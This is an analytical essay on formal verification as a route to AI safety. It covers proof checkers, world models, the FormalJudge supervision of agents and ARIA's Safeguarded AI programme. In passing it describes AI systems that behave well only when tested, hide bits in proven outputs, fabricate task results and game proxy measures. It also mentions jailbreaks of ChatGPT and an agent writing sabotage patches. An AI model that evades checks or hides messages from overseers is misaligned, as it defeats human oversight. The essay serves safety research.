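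They then asked an AI agent to play the attacker by writing a patch that looked like an ordinary improvement and left the meaning of the source code unchanged, but triggered a known compiler bug. The agent succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, at about $40 per project. Four of its 12 successful patches caused wrong outputs, and the other eight made a program fail on a valid input.

One patch was for a photo editor whose brightness setting runs from −128 to 127. Because 128 is outside that range, the patch leaves the −128 case to the old code. The faulty compiler gets the test for that case wrong, so the program returns the original photo in place of the darkened one. The patched source code is correct, and a reviewer could prove it. A hospital could have the same problem if it accepted source code and a proof from a stranger, then compiled the code with a faulty compiler.

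### Moving the boundary

Engineers can avoid trusting the compiler by proving the compiled code, as the seL4 and OSS-Verify teams did, or by using a verified compiler such as CompCert. They then depend on a model of the processor, and if they also verify the processor's design, they depend on the factory that makes the chip and on the physics of its transistors. This is progress because random physical faults are easier to measure than design errors, and duplicate parts protect against them. But a model that describes only the results of instructions still misses Spectre, no matter how many layers the proof covers. Adding timing to the model would help, though an attacker might then measure the chip's power consumption instead.

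Listing all of a proof's assumptions lets other people test them. In October 2025 the company behind SP1 announced proofs that a new version correctly carried out 62 processor instructions. Gunton (2026) examined the axioms and conditions behind those proofs in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*. One instruction adds two numbers, sets the last bit of the sum to zero, and jumps to the resulting address. SP1 did not set the last bit to zero, so a sum of 1,001 crashed the machine instead of sending the program to address 1,000. The theorem for this instruction was valid because it assumed that the sum was always divisible by four. A standard set of tests that did not rely on this assumption exposed the fault.

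An AI-assisted audit then found a theorem that was vacuous because it required the same value to be both 0 and 1. Other theorems compared an instruction for reading two or four bytes with the rule for reading one. Several proofs were unfinished or missing. In the end, 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs. All of this was visible in published files, but someone still had to read them. A list of assumptions contains only those that people have noticed or that the proof system forces them to state. The Wi-Fi proofs could hardly have listed "the phone installs the key only once" if nobody working on them had thought that a phone might do otherwise.

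Engineers can also test whether the assumptions hold. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that repeats network messages, interrupts disk writes and makes system calls fail. It detects 13 of their 16 bugs, although they already knew of those bugs when they designed it. A system can continue such checks in service. ModelPlex's model monitor, for example, compares the level in a tank with the predicted level. A pump could measure the flow in the tube and stop if the liquid moved faster than the motor should push it. This would replace the assumption that the motor works with the assumption that the flow sensor works. A second sensor would catch a random failure of the first, but not a mistake in how the factory calibrated both.

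Barwise wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a program's user. A good model of the user might have to cover what she believes about the program, what she wants, and whether she can handle a mouse quickly and accurately. He also observed that many so-called bugs in widely used programs arise because the designers failed to foresee a situation or a way of using the program, not because of programming errors.

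Suppose the pump calculates each dose in micrograms from the volume it delivers and the concentration a nurse types in. If the bag is ten times as strong as the nurse believes, the limiter will approve a dose of 100 micrograms and the patient will receive 1,000. The pump could instead read a barcode on the bag, but it would then rely on someone having attached the right label. If the scanner is slow, a nurse with six patients waiting may keep a spare label on the pump and scan that. Unlike processors, people change how they work when engineers add a safeguard, so a model of the ward that was accurate before the scanner arrived may be wrong a month later.

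## The case for putting advanced AI under proof checkers

Some researchers hope to let powerful AI systems act only when a checker has accepted a proof that their actions are safe. This would require proving much more than how nurses bypass a barcode scanner, which is hard to model even on a single ward.

### Provably safe AI and guaranteed safe AI

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the boldest version of the case, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. It proposes extending proof-carrying code from software to hardware. A chip powerful enough to run an AGI would run a program only if it came with a proof that the program obeys agreed rules. An AI system would be allowed to write the program and the proof, but not the checker. DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would have similar controls.

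They do not expect these programs to be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do a task, and other AI tools would turn what it had learned into ordinary code with a proof. They think the code need not run slower than the network, because networks are better than other software at learning an algorithm but not at running one that is already known.

A year later Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in a broader proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, let the AI system remain an unreadable network, provided that a verifier approves either the system or each of its outputs. Their design has three parts:

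```
world model            what happens if the AI system does this?
safety specification   which outcomes are acceptable?
verifier               a proof that the outcome will be acceptable,
                       or an upper limit on the chance that it won't
```

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades a world model, a safety specification and a verifier by how much safety each would give. On the verifier scale, a standard set of tests is at level 2 out of 10. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the developer can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked. Level 10 is a proof short enough for a person to read.

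Both papers rely on much the same argument:

1. Tests cannot rule out rare catastrophic failures.
2. People can trust a proof checker even if they cannot trust the AI system that wrote the proof.
3. Someone can state the feared harms in a formal language.
4. Someone can model the world well enough to prove that those harms will not happen.
5. People will accept the cost and the delay.

If all of this is true, powerful AI systems should have to supply proofs before they act.

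### Are tests enough?

Testing would take hundreds of thousands of years to show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. AI systems are even harder to test, partly because many of their users try to break them. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and that users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then, so even a very long record without failures would be weak evidence that it is safe.

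Tests are not enough, and Tegmark and Omohundro go further, arguing that any safety property without a proof can probably be violated. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorems), by which anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI system may find it.

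In principle, a computer with a finite number of states either has some series of inputs that leads to a bad state or can be proved safe by listing every state it can reach. But that list could be too long for anyone to write down, so a system could be safe even though nobody will ever have a proof. A missing proof is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the system has a hole. This reasoning also covers only the states in the formal description, and attacks such as Spectre exploit what the description leaves out.

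### Can people trust the checker and not the AI?

The best-supported part of the argument is that a checker can test whether a proof follows the rules, whoever wrote it. Such a checker can be short, and Tegmark and Omohundro point to one for the Metamath proof language that is only 300 lines of Python. AI systems found errors in Lean's kernel in 2026, which shows that a checker can be wrong, but people can repair it, prove it correct and run several others alongside it.

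An AI system could hide a message in an output that has a valid proof. Suppose the pump's specification accepts any whole number of milligrams from 0 to 10. An AI system that chooses the dose then has 11 options each time, enough to pass about three and a half bits of hidden information to another system that reads the pump's log. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a second proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. This would work for some mathematical problems, but most useful requests, such as "write me a program that does this", have an enormous number of correct answers. For those requests, Ammann proposes limiting how much information the choice of answer can carry.

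It can also be hard to know which machine a proof is about. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, imagines a DNA synthesiser that comes with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. The buyer can check the proof but cannot easily confirm that the machine has the circuits the proof describes. The user of an online chatbot cannot inspect the machine at all. Ammann answers that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system, but agrees that this requires hardware nobody has tampered with. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need continual physical inspections, which seems right for a treaty between rival countries. The problem is much smaller for a hospital that runs its own checker on its own computer.

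### "Never writes outside its memory" and "harms nobody"

Some safety requirements are easy to state. A program that may use only the memory between two addresses has to satisfy this:

```
for every input and every step of the run:
    if the step writes to address a,
    then  first <= a  and  a <= last
```

Every word of the statement has an exact meaning in the model of the processor. If the statement is false, some run violates it, and nobody would dispute the violation.

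Now suppose an AI system manages a hospital's infusion pumps and proposes to move two of them from ward A to ward B. The hospital wants a proof that the plan harms nobody. An obvious first attempt is:

```
for every person p:
    p is no worse off with the plan than without it
```

Checking that a plan leaves nobody worse off requires knowing what would have happened without the plan, which nobody can observe. It also requires a definition of "worse off" that covers pain, delay and risk. Even with both, the condition is too strict. A plan that may save a life in ward B fails if one patient in ward A has to wait ten minutes longer. Leaving the pumps where they are always passes, even if the patient in ward B dies, because nobody is worse off than they would have been without the plan.

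The hospital could instead require that the expected number of deaths not rise. This is easier to state as a formula, but it ignores every harm short of death and allows a plan that sacrifices one patient to save two. A prover cannot determine whether that is morally acceptable.

The hospital also cannot safely replace harm with something easier to measure. If it counts pump alarms, an AI system trying to reduce them could take pumps away from the patients whose alarms go off most often. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. They also admit that they have no easy definition of harmful advice from a chatbot. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. A rule against advice that the system believes is harmful would require a way to read its beliefs.

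The best reply is that engineers don't have to define harm. Ammann would have them list the situations a system must never enter, and make the list stricter than necessary. The hospital could require every ward to have at least three working pumps at all times. This rule will block some good plans, but the staff can read it and argue about it, and a prover can check plans against it. Dalrymple and colleagues add that other approaches to AI safety face the same difficulty. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers also builds in an idea of what they want, and that idea is much harder to inspect than a written rule.

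This reply successfully defends the premise only for harms that someone has thought to list and can define. Ammann does not think it covers harm in general. She considers natural language too open a domain for formal safety specifications and does not recommend the approach for chatbots. That is a large concession, because many AI systems affect the world mainly through what they write.

### A trial with AI agents

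Language models can now help turn requests into logic. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way to supervise AI agents. Usually, another language model reads a record of the agent's work and gives a verdict, but a plausible account can mislead it. In FormalJudge, the model instead answers small factual questions, and the SMT solver Z3 combines the answers.

In the team's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel stay that does not start before the flight arrives. The agent books a flight for $450, arriving on 16 March, and a hotel for $300 from 15 March:

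```
450 + 300  <=  800                       true
check-in 15 March  >=  arrival 16 March  false
```

The agent fails, however well it explains itself.

The team tested the method on the work of seven models, using three benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench is about using tools safely. VitaBench consists of errands such as ordering food and booking travel. In Deceivers, agents may invent a result when they cannot complete a task. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judging model, these are the average percentages of correct verdicts over the seven agents:

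| Benchmark | Model alone | Model writing Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 59.9 | 66.4 | 76.2 |
| VitaBench | 66.2 | 69.8 | 74.8 |
| Deceivers | 65.4 | 74.7 | 93.7 |

The paper reports an average gain of 16.6 percentage points over the model alone, though the results in its main table average nearly 18. A judging model with 7 billion parameters also detected deception by an agent ten times its size more than 90% of the time. When agents were shown the checks they had failed and tried again, Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% after three rounds, but a 7-billion-parameter model reached only 49.4%.

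These results are encouraging for everyday supervision but far from a guarantee. On two of the benchmarks, about a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong. Verdicts also counted as correct when they agreed with the majority of three AI models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5 itself, so shared mistakes would not show up. The team attributes most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes breaks a request into the wrong conditions or misreads what the agent did.

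It is also unclear how much the proofs contribute. For a finished trip, all the dates and prices are fixed, so a few lines of Python would give the same verdict from the same facts. The advantage over the judge that wrote Python probably comes from asking smaller questions. A prover would matter more if it had to cover every trip an agent might book.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson considers this the weakest part of the proposal. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in its software. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Even if proof had prevented every software failure, about 40% of the missions would still have failed.

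Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a verifier for DNA synthesis that would keep the risk from each sequence below a set limit. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulation would need to start from measurements of a real body, and nobody can make them in enough detail.

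Ammann replies that a model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. Engineers call this a sound overapproximation. Examples include the ranges in abstract interpretation and the braking monitor's allowance for full acceleration. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could let it into a human cell. This would reject some useful gene therapies and miss sequences that do harm in other ways, but it is far easier than simulating a body.

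Omohundro's answer to the same objection is even simpler. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This design is sensible, but it relies on biologists to judge which sequences are safe. The 2023 paper described something more ambitious, in which AI systems would have to prove new biochemical designs safe for humans.

The vaguer the model, the fewer useful actions the AI system can prove safe, especially when the model includes people. Suppose a drug bag may be up to ten times as strong as the nurse typed in. To keep every patient below 500 micrograms, the pump could deliver no more than 50 by its own calculation, so a patient whose bag was entered correctly would get at most a tenth of the permitted dose. If a model allows for anything a person might do, the AI system often won't be able to prove any useful action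 safe. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a developer of software-testing tools, made this objection in a comment on Ammann's post, calling it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible.

Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, which represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot could beat most people, but as Ammann notes, the simulation had no proven limit on its error. The example shows that a crude model can be good enough to win at table tennis, but a proof requires more than that.

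Part of the dispute is about what the proposal promises. Dickson accuses its supporters of expecting to prove a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe objected that the 2024 paper asks only for a limit on the probability of harm. That is correct, although "provably impossible" in the 2023 paper does suggest zero. Dalrymple and colleagues also explain how doubts about the world model can enter the result. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that provably works in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

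```
(1 - ε)^n
```

Under this formula, the guarantee weakens quickly as the system keeps acting, even if its model is rarely wrong. If an AI system acts once a second and its model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each time, the guarantee falls to 37% after a million seconds, or about 12 days. To have 99.9% confidence over a year, ε would have to be about 3 in 100 billion. The only way to measure so low a rate would be to watch the model make correct predictions for an extremely long time, and the proof was supposed to avoid the need for such lengthy testing.

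Ammann proposes to prove safety for a short period at a time, with a simpler backup controller ready to take over, as in Simplex. The guarantee in this example is 99.994% for a single minute. But a year has more than half a million minutes, and their risks add up unless a monitor detects that the model is going wrong in time for the backup to recover. The approach suits a power grid, where engineers can measure voltages continuously and know what a safe state is, much better than it suits advice to a government, where harm may take years to appear.

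Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI system would need a very good understanding of the world to carry out a complicated plan to take control from people, and that if such an understanding is possible, so is a world model accurate enough for safety. But the verifier's task is harder than the attacker's, because the verifier needs a model that is right about every plan an AI system might propose, while an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works.

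Advocates' last defence is that every method of making AI safe depends on some beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes these beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write them down. Hatfield-Dodds replies in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

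### Who would accept the cost?

Tegmark and Omohundro compare the cost of their proposal with the world's economic output in 2023, about $105 trillion, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. Almost anyone would pay that for certain survival, but no single buyer faces this choice. A company that replaces its neural networks with verified code pays the full cost and may lose customers to competitors that do not, while everyone shares the benefit.

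They would solve this with regulation, which they compare to the approval of new drugs. A country benefits from keeping unapproved drugs out of its shops whatever other countries do, but the rule for chips would have to apply wherever anyone makes or uses powerful ones. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a technical solution is not enough unless the whole world adopts it. They expect the cost of each proof to fall over time, because developers could reuse a world model and specification for many AI systems.

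Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks it would be hard to restrict AI to answering questions, as Omohundro would like. Someone can ask such a system which action to take next, send the answer to a robot and repeat. A proof checker between the system and the robot could stop dangerous actions, but only if the robot's owner wants one there.

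The other drawback is delay. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that AI may have to reach AGI before it can turn its own knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late. Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs but much less with models and specifications. That prediction has been fairly accurate so far. In OSS-Verify, Claude wrote the proofs, but experts still had to build the processor model. Ammann expected AI assistants to help experts write models as well, and that may still happen.

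The first two of the five premises are sound, with some care about the checker. The next two hold for well-understood machines and for harms that someone can list, and the last depends on politics. Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, and about powerful general AI when arguing that it is important. He adds that the arguments often come from different people. Even so, a case for controlling advanced AI must show that the approach is both feasible and important for the same systems.

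### Proving the software around an AI system

A more modest proposal avoids most of these difficulties. Engineers would verify the software that confines the AI system, controls what it can reach, and protects it from theft, without trying to verify the system's plans. They would also require proofs for any program the system writes that has a clear specification.

A typical requirement is that a program in one part of a computer's memory cannot read another part, which is very similar to the memory condition above. Proving this requires a formal model of the processor and operating system, but no theory of what harms a patient or a voter. Engineers have already proved such a property for the seL4 microkernel.

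Both founding papers suggest projects to start with. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a proof that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Even this specification needs some thought, because someone who steals a password has valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. They think such projects would be worthwhile even if the larger plan failed.

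The critics mostly support software verification. Dickson wants it used to keep bugs out of the software that runs power plants and waterworks. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours AI-written software with proofs, but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Another participant in the discussion under Ammann's post replied that a well-behaved AI system is little help if someone steals a copy and uses it against its makers. That is a strong reason to include security in AI safety, though security does not make the AI system itself behave well.

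The modest proposal also fits the way many researchers now divide up the field. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. The planning committee for the resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), included Tegmark, Russell and Bengio. *The Singapore Consensus* recommends several layers of defence, grouped into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. Verification belongs to the second group.

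The document defines verification broadly, as any "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification, so good test results could count as well as proofs. Song and colleagues treat validation, which asks whether the specification meets people's needs, as a separate task. Under the strong proposal, a proof about an AI system's effects would therefore still leave open whether the specification was the right one. The layers leave plenty of room for verified isolation and access control, which are useful even when other defences fail. The document also states that technical measures are necessary but not sufficient, and that safety will also depend on how people manage risks.

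### The Safeguarded AI programme changes course

The largest question about the strong proposal was whether anyone could build it, and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to try. Its Safeguarded AI programme, directed by David Dalrymple, lead author on the guaranteed safe AI paper, published its first plan in early 2024. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that successful examples would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks proofs before letting an action through.

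The programme had three parts: building tools for writing models and proofs, training AI systems to use those tools, and developing applications. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the agency would improve the tools instead of training specialised systems, because general-purpose AI had improved so quickly that such training no longer seemed the best use of the money.

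Nora Ammann, who had defended the approach against Dickson, later became director and set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026). She writes that the programme has cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to the tools. The tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write models and proofs together, while people review the specifications and assumptions. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, on which most business databases still rely.

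The new plan also reflects a judgement that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will therefore try to make society more resilient to AI, beginning with cybersecurity. It starts there because AI systems are getting better at attacking software, and engineers already know how to produce proofs about software. The programme plans to extend the work to medical devices, energy and transport as the tools improve.

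This moves the programme much closer to the modest proposal, but not for the reasons Dickson gave. ARIA moved the money because AI progressed faster than it had expected, and changed the focus because agreement among governments looked less likely. Neither reason shows that adequate world models are impossible, and ARIA said in 2025 that it still believed in the original vision. Applications under the new plan can still include AI systems that control physical equipment, with a monitor and a backup controller. But the programme ends in 2027, and work on cybersecurity will do little to test whether anyone can model a hospital ward.

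Ammann also lists open questions, including how far the programme's methods depend on AI systems that are already fairly trustworthy. A checker can reject a bad proof from any source, but the programme also wants AI agents to help people write the models and specifications, where a subtle mistake could pass every check. The programme is therefore watching whether current methods of training AI to behave well keep working as the systems become more capable.
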